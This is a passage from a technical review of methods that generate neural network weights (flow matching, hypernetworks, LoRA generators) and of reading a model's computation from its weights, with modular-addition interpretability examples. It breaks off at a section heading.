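Two later generators, DeepWeightFlow and the one by Piven and colleagues, use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It treats generation as a journey through weight space that starts at random noise at time 0 and arrives at a trained network at time 1. Training consists of four steps, repeated many times:

1. Draw a vector of random noise w₀, a trained network w₁ from the collection, and a time t between 0 and 1.
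2. Find the point on the straight line between them at that time, wₜ = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁.
3. Give the generator only wₜ and t, and have it predict a velocity v(wₜ, t).
4. Adjust the generator to reduce the squared error ‖v(wₜ, t) − (w₁ − w₀)‖².

The correct velocity is w₁ − w₀ because moving at that velocity for one unit of time leads from w₀ to w₁. To generate a network, the sampler starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps from time 0 to time 1.

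A generator that minimised this error perfectly would only copy its training networks. Suppose the collection contains two networks, each with a single weight, 2 in one and 4 in the other, and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At time 0.9, the generator receives the point 3.5. If the journey led to 2, it must have started at (3.5 − 0.9 × 2)/0.1 = 17, which is practically impossible for such noise. If it led to 4, it started at −1, which is ordinary. The best prediction is then the velocity 4 − (−1) = 5, and moving at 5 for the remaining 0.1 ends exactly at 4. The same reasoning applies to any finite collection, so every journey would end at a training network.

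A generator can therefore produce new networks only by fitting its training set imperfectly, and this is useful only if those networks work. Its design determines which errors it makes. Image generators tend to make errors that yield plausible new images, but a generator that treats weights as a plain list may produce networks that don't work.

### Aligning the training networks first

In DeepWeightFlow (January 2026), Gupta and colleagues train 100 networks from separate random starts and reorder the neurons of each to match a reference network. They then train the generator, a simple feedforward network, on the reordered weights. For transformers, they first pair up the attention heads and then align the dimensions within each pair.

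The generated networks perform nearly as well as the originals. On MNIST, their accuracy was 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for the originals. On CIFAR-10, generated ResNet-18s reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent. DeepWeightFlow also generated all the weights of a 118-million-parameter language model that predicts review scores, and matched the originals' performance. Generating a ResNet-18 takes between one and two seconds.

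Gupta and colleagues pass images through each generated ResNet to recompute the running averages in its batch normalisation layers. Without this correction, the generated ResNet-18s were only 10 per cent accurate, which is chance. The reported ResNet accuracy therefore depends on those images as well as on the generated weights.

Gupta and colleagues chose separately trained networks partly in response to Zeng and colleagues' criticism of p-diff. Their measurements still suggest copying, although they present the generated networks as diverse. On MNIST, a generated network was on average 1.75 from the nearest training network, while training networks were at least about 23 from one another, or about 13 times as far. For the ResNet-18s, the distances were 0.36 and 28, a ratio of more than 75. The ratio for HyperDiffusion was about 16.

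The distances from the training networks to their nearest generated networks fit the same explanation. If each of the 100 generated MNIST networks were a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen training network, about 37 of the 100 training networks would by chance have no copy. Those would be about 23 from the nearest generated network, and the others would be about 1.75 away. The average distance would then be about 9.5, with a standard deviation of about 10.3. The reported values are 9.7 and 10.4.

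The paper's main evidence of novelty is a comparison with noise. The generated networks' errors overlapped with those of the training networks about as much as noisy copies' errors did, but the generated networks also differed from the noisy copies. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the generated networks are not just training networks with noise added. However, two noisy copies of the same network also differ from each other, because each has its own noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, one of the levels in the comparison, also moves a network of 26,506 weights by about 0.01 × √26,506 ≈ 1.6, close to the 1.75 above.

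Alignment made little difference unless the generator was small. With a large generator, MNIST accuracy was 96.2 per cent with or without alignment. With the smallest generator, it was 57.8 per cent with alignment and 25.5 per cent without. We would also expect this if the generators were copying, since one large enough to store 100 networks separately can do so whether or not their neurons correspond.

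For the ResNet-18s, the method also limits what the generator can produce. Gupta and colleagues compress the networks with principal component analysis before training the generator, and 100 networks vary along at most 99 directions. Every generated ResNet-18 is therefore a weighted sum of the 100 training networks, with coefficients that add up to 1, so its weights cannot contain entirely new features.

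In *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation*, Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk store each shape or image as a low-rank adaptation of one pretrained base network, which makes the networks comparable from the start. Combined with latent diffusion, these weights produced higher-quality results than existing weight-generation methods. Better quality does not by itself show that the outputs are new, since the aeroplanes HyperDiffusion copied from its training examples were also of good quality.

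### Building the symmetry into the generator

Piven and colleagues (September 2026) train their generator on networks whose neurons are left in arbitrary order. The generator, a permutation-equivariant graph metanetwork, takes a partly noisy network and predicts a velocity for each weight.

Aligning the training networks doesn't change such a generator's average training error. Reordering a trained network w₁ has the same effect as leaving it alone and reordering the noise w₀ in the opposite way, and the noise is equally likely in every order. Consistent with this proof, the networks generated for MNIST were 94.4 per cent accurate when the generator was trained on unaligned networks and 94.3 per cent accurate when it was trained on aligned ones.

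Copying is still possible with this symmetry, because a perfectly fitted model would generate only training networks with their neurons reordered. But whatever the model learns from one ordering now applies to all the others. Each MNIST network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which gives (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, orderings.

The collections are also much larger than DeepWeightFlow's. One has 10,000 MNIST classifiers with 26,506 weights each, and the other has 50,000 small convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers with 19,450 weights each, all trained from different seeds. After generating a network, Piven and colleagues refine it by mixing in fresh noise and rerunning the flow from partway through, ten times. This refinement uses no images or training networks, and it raised accuracy by 1.8 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10.

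### A joint score for quality and novelty

High accuracy can come from copying, and low similarity to the training set can come from networks that don't work. Piven and colleagues therefore compute three numbers for each generated network:

- its accuracy on the test set
- its highest overlap in errors with any training network
- its highest weight similarity to any training network, measured by cosine after reordering the neurons to match

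They compute the same three numbers for 1,000 of the training networks, comparing each with all the others in the collection. A good generator should produce networks with similar numbers. In particular, the generated networks should be about as similar to the training networks as separately trained networks are to each other, rather than as different as possible.

To score a generator, Piven and colleagues divide each of the three numbers by a fixed scale so that all three affect the score. They pair each generated network with a different training network, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between their numbers. The Joint Wasserstein Similarity is 1 minus the typical remaining difference per number.

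The MNIST averages show roughly how the score is calculated. The generated networks had an accuracy of 0.944, an error overlap of 0.469 and a weight similarity of 0.553, compared with 0.959, 0.559 and 0.557 for the training networks. After scaling, the differences are about 0.016, 0.161 and 0.007. Their root mean square is 0.09, which gives a score of 0.91.

These are some of the MNIST results. SANE, the successor to Hyper-Representations, uses the same kind of density estimate here:

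| Networks | Accuracy (%) | Weight similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 95.9 | 0.557 | 1.00 |
| Training networks with noise added | 92.2 | 0.971 | 0.54 |
| p-diff | 9.9 | 0.404 | 0.25 |
| DeepWeightFlow, unaligned | 10.9 | 0.531 | 0.27 |
| DeepWeightFlow, aligned | 72.9 | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| SANE | 93.9 | 0.941 | 0.59 |
| Piven and colleagues | 94.4 | 0.553 | 0.91 |

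SANE generates accurate networks, but their weights are almost as close to those of its training networks as noisy copies are. P-diff produces no working networks when it is given separately trained networks instead of networks from one run. On CIFAR-10, Piven and colleagues' generator scored 0.92, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. The networks from Piven and colleagues' generator were 75.3 per cent accurate, compared with 79.6 per cent for the training collection.

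DeepWeightFlow produced MNIST classifiers that were 96 per cent accurate when trained on 100 unaligned networks, but classifiers at chance when trained on 10,000. The two results are comparable because the networks had the same architecture and training recipe in both studies. Piven and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, but they first reproduced its published results and tried 72 versions of it on MNIST. In another experiment, they varied the size of the collection from 100 to 50,000 networks. With small collections, DeepWeightFlow was accurate but its outputs were nearly identical to training networks, which supports the case that its original results came from copying.

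### Are the new networks really new?

Piven and colleagues match the neurons before comparing weights, which should expose shuffled copies, although the matching is approximate and might occasionally miss one. Overlap in errors doesn't depend on neuron order, and for their generated MNIST networks it was lower than between separate training runs. Almost exact copies would have overlapped much more, since networks from the training set with a little noise added scored 0.86, compared with 0.47 for the generated ones.

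The generated networks are also unlikely to be blends of several training networks. If two networks have the same length as vectors and a cosine of 0.5, their average has a cosine of 0.87 with each of them. Even the average of a great many such networks has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The generated networks' closest matches had an average cosine of 0.553 on MNIST and 0.630 on CIFAR-10, lower than simple averages of aligned networks would give.

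Tests with networks of new sizes provide further evidence against exact copying. Piven and colleagues trained one generator on 100,000 networks, with 16 architectures, for 20 tabular datasets. Its outputs averaged 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent for the networks it learned from. When it generated networks with hidden layers 1.5 times as wide as any it had learned from for the same task, accuracy was 82.4 per cent. With layers half as wide, it was 79.0 per cent. A network cannot be an exact copy of one with a different number of neurons, although it could reuse some of that network's neurons.

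Generative models can therefore learn from weights without copying, at least when the networks have tens of thousands of weights and the collection contains thousands of networks. The experiments don't completely separate the effect of symmetry from that of collection size, but the alternatives did much worse with the same 10,000 or 50,000 networks. In the experiment on collection size, making two of the alternatives five times larger did not close the gap.

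### How closely do they match the distribution?

Piven and colleagues trained 100 more MNIST networks in the ordinary way, and these had a joint score of 0.99. The generated networks' score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that they are indistinguishable from trained ones.

The score is also insensitive to accuracy. In the calculation above, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the overlap in errors. If the generated networks had differed from real ones only in accuracy, they would have scored about 0.99, the same as real networks, even though they make over a third more errors. Yet accuracy alone would be enough to identify most of them, because they are 1.5 points worse on average and the training networks' accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

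A generator could also match all three numbers for each network while missing whole groups of solutions that training finds, or while producing variations on a few new networks. To check for the second problem, Piven and colleagues compared 100 generated MNIST networks with one another and found no near-duplicates. The average similarity to the closest of the other 99 was 0.529, not much lower than the 0.553 to the closest of 10,000 training networks. We would expect a closer match among 10,000 candidates than among 99, so the generated networks may be somewhat less varied than real ones. The same measurement on 100 trained networks would settle this.

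Scale is a more practical obstacle. The CIFAR-10 generator has 77 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the 19,450-weight networks it produces. Because graph metanetworks need so much memory, Piven and colleagues leave larger networks to future work. They call it an open challenge to generate weights for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

Generating networks also doesn't save time yet. Training one of the CIFAR-10 networks takes 86 seconds, while generating and refining one takes 25. But the method first required training 50,000 networks, then training the generator for 60 hours on eight graphics processors. If all processor time counts equally, the method would save time overall only after generating about 100,000 networks.

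A generator would be more worthwhile if it could produce networks for tasks on which nobody had trained one. In the closest experiment, Piven and colleagues trained 5,000 classifiers on census data from California and 5,000 on data from Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They labelled the two sets 0 and 1. Given labels between 0 and 1, the generator produced single networks that did about as well across both places as a pair of networks, one from each place, with their outputs combined. The intermediate labels were new, but the generator had been trained on networks from both places. The generator for the 20 tabular datasets also identifies each task by a label, which contains no information about the data, so it cannot produce a network for a twenty-first. Piven and colleagues suggest replacing the label with a summary of the dataset itself.

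## Can weights be generated from a description of the data or the task?

A generator can be tested on new tasks if its input is a description of the task in words or a sample of the data, rather than an arbitrary label. Copying a network from its training set is not enough unless that network also does well on the new task, so this is a stricter test of the link between data and weights. To pass, the generated weights should beat two simple baselines: the existing network from the most similar task, and a single network trained on all the known tasks together, which ignores the description.

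### Imitating weights or optimising performance

Researchers can train a weight generator in two ways. In imitation, they first train a network for each known task, then train the generator to output weights close to that network's. In task training, they don't need these networks. They insert the generated weights into a model, run the model on examples of the task, and adjust the generator to lower the model's loss.

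Training a generator to match existing weights can give a different result from training it on the task loss. Suppose an adapter adds b·a·x to a layer's output, and two training runs on similar tasks end with (b, a) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both adapters add 2x. If the two tasks have nearly the same description, a generator that minimises squared distance to the weights outputs their average, (0, 0), which adds nothing. A generator trained on the task loss can output any pair whose product is 2, since every such pair adds 2x.

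Only success at imitating a collection of trained weights shows that the collection is learnable. Success at task training shows that training can find a function from descriptions to useful weights, but ordinary training might never produce weights with the same pattern.

### Text-to-LoRA

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Text-to-LoRA*. Their generator is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. An existing text model turns a task description into a vector, and the hypernetwork combines it with learned vectors for the layer and the type of matrix. It then outputs the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter for that layer and matrix type. A full set of these matrices for the language model Mistral-7B has 3.4 million numbers, and the hypernetworks have between 5 and 55 million parameters. The researchers trained them on 479 language tasks, each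 with 128 descriptions written by GPT-4o mini.

A hypernetwork trained to reproduce nine adapters from descriptions of their tasks matched the adapters' average score of 73.3 per cent on those tasks. It scored 72.2 per cent when the descriptions were reworded, but only 51.4 per cent when they described the wrong tasks, so its output depended on the text. When the target was all 479 adapters, the reproductions kept only about 65 per cent of the originals' performance.

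For the test on unseen tasks, Charakorn and colleagues used ten standard benchmarks, including science questions, arithmetic and programming. These are the average scores. The rows for the two training modes average three sizes of hypernetwork, each trained for about ten hours:

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 55.8 |
| Task description added to the prompt | 60.6 |
| Average of separately trained adapters | 60.9 |
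| Text-to-LoRA, imitation | 61.8 |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 66.3 |
| Text-to-LoRA, task training | 66.3 |

Imitation did barely better than averaging adapters, which requires no description and no generator. A larger hypernetwork didn't help, since all three sizes scored between 61.7 and 62.0. Task training did better, and the best task-trained hypernetwork reached 67.7 after longer training, but that is only 1.4 points above a single adapter trained on all the tasks. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore doesn't depend on the description. The margin over that adapter was 0.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 on Gemma-2-2B.

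The benchmarks also partly resemble the training tasks, because most of them, like many of the training tasks, are multiple-choice tests. Programming is the exception, because no training task involved writing code. The best hypernetwork scored 51.9 per cent on one programming benchmark, against 48.1 for the single adapter and 52.1 for an adapter trained on that benchmark. On the other programming benchmark, it scored slightly below the single adapter. Its weakest result was on choosing the right ending for a passage, where it scored 66.5 and an adapter trained for the task scored 92.6.

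### Do similar tasks have similar adapters?

To find out why imitation failed, Charakorn and colleagues compared the 479 adapters with adapters trained on three of the benchmarks. For each pair, they measured the similarity of the task descriptions and the cosine similarity of the weights, with each adapter's A and B written out as one list. The two measures had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.01. If a task's description doesn't indicate which adapters its own adapter will resemble, it gives a generator that imitates weights little information about what to produce.

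Adapters from tasks with similar descriptions did perform somewhat better on the benchmark, but these correlations were also low (0.14 to 0.27). Charakorn and colleagues conclude that adapters can behave similarly without being close together in weight space.

That conclusion partly reflects how they compared the weights. Different pairs of A and B can have the same product, as in the tiny example above. When Charakorn and colleagues compared the products instead, the correlations rose to 0.38, 0.17 and 0.31. The weight changes themselves are therefore modestly related to the descriptions, but the choice of factors had hidden this. However, a hypernetwork trained to imitate the products did no better on unseen tasks. A shortage of examples may also explain the failure, since 479 adapters provide only 479 examples to imitate, which is few for learning a function with 3.4 million outputs.

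The task-trained hypernetwork has similar internal activations for similar tasks, such as the two programming benchmarks. We can infer little from this about ordinary adapters, because the hypernetwork's task training didn't include any.

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already used task training from descriptions, with an earlier kind of adapter. Follow-up work has mostly put such generators to new uses. *PRISP* (2026) builds on Text-to-LoRA to personalise language models, and *vSFT* (2026) lists successors that turn documents, code repositories and agents' skills into adapters. *vSFT* itself uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights after each round of verbal feedback.

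### Imitation from a sample of prompts

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from imitation. Its generator takes a batch of unlabelled questions from a dataset, such as 128 common-sense questions, and outputs an adapter. The generator learned from many checkpoints of adapters for a few datasets, paired at random with batches of questions from the same dataset. For each of seven common-sense datasets, the researchers trained a generator on the other six and tested it on the one left out. On the left-out datasets, the generated adapters beat the training adapters by an average of 21 percentage points.

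The training adapters are a weak baseline because they were trained for other datasets. On a set of true-or-false questions they averaged 13.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they presumably often failed to answer in the required format. The generated adapters scored 44.9 per cent on the same questions, still below chance. They scored 50.0 per cent on another dataset with two options and 25.9 per cent on one with four, about what guessing would give. On these three datasets, the improvement could come entirely from answering in the right format.

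Comparisons with the unmodified base model are more informative, and their results are mixed. Accuracy rose from 38.3 to 51.6 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but only from 64.4 to 66.3 per cent on school arithmetic. On a programming benchmark, the reported rise was from 32.3 to 64.1 per cent, but the higher score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the generated adapter scored 32.7 per cent. If the base model's score is also for one attempt, the adapter made almost no difference.

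Liang and colleagues also varied the number of training datasets. The generated adapters outperformed the training adapters by 12.1 points with six datasets and had no advantage with two. One would expect this if the generator learns a relation between questions and weights, but six datasets are very few from which to infer one. Testing the average of the six datasets' adapters, as Charakorn and colleagues did with their own adapters, would show how much the questions contribute.

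### Generating image classifiers from images

Bedionita, Andreis and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation*, use example images to describe a dataset. One network compresses the weights of trained classifiers, another summarises their datasets, and a diffusion model learns to generate compressed weights for a given summary.

Bedionita and colleagues got their best results on unseen datasets by generating only the last layer, on top of a fixed pretrained network. With a generated last layer, a ResNet-18 was 33.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, or 60.4 per cent when the dataset summary used features from CLIP. In a test with five new categories and one example image of each, a small network reached 61.1 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for the best competing method. For that test, however, they generated 50 last layers per task and averaged the three most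 accurate.

Generating a last layer is also much easier than generating a whole network, because the earlier layers, which are the same for every task, already turn images into useful features. A good weight vector for a class tends to point towards the average features of its images, as in neural collapse, and anyone with a few images of each class can compute that average directly. Bedionita and colleagues generated a whole network for classifying 100 types of aircraft. After one pass of training over the data, it was 1.43 per cent accurate, compared with 1.24 per cent for a network pretrained on ImageNet and given the same training, and 1 per cent for guessing.

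### Aligning weights with datasets

In that method, the summaries of weights are fixed before the dataset encoder learns to match them. *WeightCLIP* trains both together, so that the datasets also shape how the method represents weights. Its autoencoder is SANE, which gives each short piece of a network's weights a vector z. A second encoder turns a set of images into a vector e of the same length. For a piece from a network trained on dataset i, the contrastive loss is

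−log [ exp(cos(z, eᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, eⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the datasets in the batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose there are three datasets and τ = 0.2. If z has a cosine of 0.8 with its own dataset and 0.2 with the others, the fraction is 0.91 and the loss is about 0.1. If all three cosines are equal, the fraction is a third and the loss is 1.1. A matching loss runs in the other direction, from datasets to weights, and a reconstruction loss keeps the vectors detailed enough to decode back into weights.

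The system was trained on 10,000 checkpoints of small convolutional networks from 20 image datasets and 1,000 checkpoints of ResNet-18s from ten. Given images from one of these datasets, the closest network in a held-out pool came from the right dataset 95 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent without the contrastive loss. TANS, a retrieval method from 2021, reached 90 per cent. The weights already contained much of this information, and the contrastive loss mainly added a correspondence between network vectors and image vectors. Without that loss, a simple classifier that compared networks only with each other still named the training dataset correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent with it.

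To generate a network for a new dataset, a further small model maps the dataset's vector to a full set of weight vectors, which the decoder turns into weights. One version of this mapper forms weighted averages of vectors from the training networks, with different proportions at each position. These are its accuracies for ResNet-18s on six datasets that played no part in training:

| Dataset | Guessing (%) | Generated, no further training (%) | Generated, one pass (%) | Random start, one pass (%) |
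|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 12.5 | 18.3 | 68.4 | 54.1 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 33.3 | 45.9 | 90.8 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 47.7 | 38.9 |
| Speed-limit signs | 25.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 26.1 |
| Honeybee pollen | 50.0 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 56.4 |
| Photographs and drawings | 10.0 | 18.1 | 35.4 | 27.0 |

Without further training, the generated networks are often only slightly more accurate than chance. *WeightCLIP* describes them as starting points suited to a dataset rather than finished models. Some of the small margins over chance may also come from selection, since the method generates several networks per dataset and reports the best ones. High accuracy may not be possible from unlabeled images, because the order of the classes in a network's output is arbitrary and the images don't reveal it.

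After one pass over the new data, the generated networks average 60.5 per cent and the randomly initialised networks 43.9. An existing network retrieved from the collection reaches 55.6 after the same training, so about 70 per cent of the generated networks' advantage comes from starting with a trained network. Before further training, the generated networks average 31.5 per cent and the retrieved ones 26.3, which suggests that mixing parts of several networks also helps.

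Another control varied the contrastive loss. On three unseen datasets, untuned accuracy was 14.5 per cent without the loss, 23.9 when only the dataset encoder adapted, and 26.6 when both encoders did. The dataset information therefore matters, but it appears to be coarse. One image can show that a dataset consists of X-rays or road signs but not how its classes differ, yet a single image as the description gave 61.1 per cent accuracy after one pass, compared with 63.8 for 100 images.

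*WeightCLIP* also combines imitation with task training. It starts from a generated network and lowers the loss on the new data by adjusting the vectors that the decoder turns into weights, rather than the weights themselves. After 20 steps with 100 images each, average accuracy was 44.9 per cent, compared with 38.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for the same number of steps. Without the contrastive loss, the same procedure reached 40.7. So what the decoder learned from existing networks can make the search for good weights more efficient, even when it can't generate those weights directly.

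### Training networks so that their weights are comparable

All these methods take the relation between tasks and weights as they find it, but the people who train the networks can make that relation simpler. Yang and colleagues did this for neural fields, which each store one image or shape as an adaptation of a shared base network. The base weights W stay frozen, and each network learns only two thin matrices, whose product rescales W entry by entry:

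W′ = W ⊙ BA

For example, if W has the rows (2, 4) and (6, 8) and BA has the rows (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), then W′ has the rows (2, 2) and (12, 8). The shared base fixes the order of the neurons. Yang and colleagues also set certain entries of A to zero in every network to limit the choice of factors. Replacing A with M⁻¹A would usually make those entries nonzero, so this constraint rules out most alternative factor pairs.

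With both constraints, training runs from very different starting values ended with similar weights, and the loss barrier between them was near zero. A linear classifier given only these weights identified which of ten categories a stored shape belonged to with 90 per cent accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that the quality of generated images and shapes correlates strongly with how regular the weight space is.

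The 90 per cent result shows that the way networks are trained can determine whether similar data lead to similar weights. It doesn't show that a task could be read as readily from the weights of a classifier or language model, because a neural field contains its shape by design. Text-to-LoRA's adapters already shared a base model, but nothing restricted how each weight change was split into A and B. Training new adapters with that split restricted, then repeating the imitation experiment, would test whether the same remedy works for language tasks.

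## Can a model's computation be read directly from its weights?

Reading a model's computation from its weights means working out the steps that a single network performs to produce an answer, without a collection of similar networks to learn from. A metanetwork can predict what a model was trained on, and an interpreter adapter can make a model output the topic of its own fine-tuning, but neither identifies those steps.

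A single weight is almost useless for understanding what a model computes. If the weight from neuron 7 to neuron 31 is 0.8, neuron 7 raises neuron 31, but we don't know what either neuron represents. The scaling symmetry also lets us change 0.8 to 8 without changing the function, as long as we rescale other weights to compensate. Only a network's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings. In a language model, they correspond to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One approach is therefore to multiply weight matrices together until the product connects tokens to tokens.

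### Reading an attention head

Besides the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, which set how strongly the current position in a text draws on each earlier one, an attention head has a value matrix W_V, which extracts information from the earlier position, and an output matrix W_O, which writes it to the current position. The embedding matrix W_E holds one vector per input token, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Two products connect tokens to tokens:

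W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E and W_U W_O W_V W_E

The query-key product is a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens. The output-value product lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Neither product changes under the symmetry of attention heads, because the matrix M cancels.

For example, take a made-up head with one dimension. The input tokens "(", "[" and "x" have the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let W_Q = (0, 0, 2), W_K = (3, 0, 0), W_V = (0, 1, 0) and W_O = (0, 4, 0)ᵀ. The score for ")" is the second entry of the final vector, and the score for "]" is minus that entry. When the current token is "x", the products give:

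| Earlier token | Attention score | Effect on ")" | Effect on "]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 2 × 3 = 6 | +4 | −4 |
| [ | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | +4 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a letter, this head attends to an earlier opening bracket and raises the score of the matching closing bracket. In the text "(x", the attention weights are in the ratio e⁶ to e⁰, or about 403 to 1, so the score of ")" rises by 3.99. This behavior can't be read from the key weight of 3 alone, because the head would behave identically with a key weight of 0.3 and a query weight of 20.

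In a real model, these tables describe only the direct path from the embedding through one head to the output. A head in a later layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. Each table also has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known complete reading of a trained transformer. The one-layer model learned to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had four attention heads and a feedforward layer, or MLP, of 512 ReLU neurons.

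The embedding matrix has 128 rows, each with 113 values, one per number. A Fourier transform rewrites each row as a sum of waves. Random values would be spread roughly evenly over the 56 possible frequencies, but the trained embedding had only six frequencies of any significant size. The later layers made real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. From these and other patterns, Nanda and colleagues inferred an algorithm, which uses w = 2πk/113 for each frequency k:

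1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), so each number becomes an angle on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For instance, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for each candidate answer c and add up the results for the five frequencies.

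The cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer, but at a single frequency a wrong answer can score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Some of the evidence comes from the weights alone. The product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding matrix connects the 512 neurons to the 113 answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this product with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size.

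The rest of the evidence required running the network. Along those ten directions, the predicted sines and cosines of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose sharply, but removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised an already tiny loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

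The network memorised its training pairs early but began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes over the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Reading the weights also showed that the circular algorithm had been forming since about pass 1,400, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

Reading a computation from weights also depends on choosing the right mathematical description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime. Their weights appear to use every frequency under the Fourier transform that suits addition, and earlier work took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. But only a few frequencies matter under the transform that suits multiplication, because the networks multiply by adding exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which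 is 5. Someone who didn't know the task was multiplication might have concluded that these weights had no simple structure.

### One task, several algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them use this algorithm, which they call the Clock. One network with ordinary attention used it. Another, whose constant attention weights both inputs equally, also had embeddings that formed circles, but it used them differently.

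The alternative is called the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint between the two inputs' points and finds which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is towards 3, and the midpoint of 9 and 9 is at 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z).

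The Pizza can be detected because it works less well when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, and the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for the correct answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for nearly opposite inputs. The Clock's score has no such factor.

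Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of the circles in each network's embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

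They then trained many networks whose attention was a mixture of ordinary and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the other networks compute their answers.

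So the task does not determine the weights, even among networks that give the same answers. It doesn't even determine which frequencies a network uses for a given algorithm. If we double every number modulo 113, every correct sum stays correct, but a wave of frequency 14 becomes one of frequency 28. No frequency fits the full addition table better than another, so the choice must come from the random initial weights, the particular pairs used for training, or other details of the training run.

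There may still be regularity at a more abstract level. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the analysis to other group operations, such as combining permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share a single abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, two networks that share it can have very different weights. Earlier studies reviewed in the 2025 paper found that one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers to add, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

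### Singular vectors and superposition

In modular addition, the researchers already knew which waves to look for. Language offers no such guide, so one might hope to get the meaningful directions from the weight matrix itself. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum

W = Σ sᵢ pᵢ qᵢᵀ

where sᵢ is a singular value. Each term detects the direction qᵢ in its input and writes the direction pᵢ to its output. To label a term, one can compare pᵢ with the unembedding vectors of all the tokens and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. This requires no data, but every direction has a list of top tokens, and people are good at finding themes in short lists. A coherent list is only a hypothesis about what the term does.

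A more basic problem is that the qᵢ must be at right angles to one another, and so must the pᵢ. A matrix with 768 rows and columns therefore has at most 768 terms, but a network may represent many more features than that by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works tolerably well if few of the features are active at once.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart, and one layer copies the two-dimensional vector unchanged. The layer's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both its singular values are 1. Any two perpendicular directions give a valid singular value decomposition, but no pair includes all three feature directions.

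The singular value decomposition also ranks directions by how much the matrix stretches them, which can differ from how much they affect the model's output. A direction with a large singular value has no effect if the layer's inputs have no component along it, or if a later layer cancels the result.

### Layers that replace relu with multiplication

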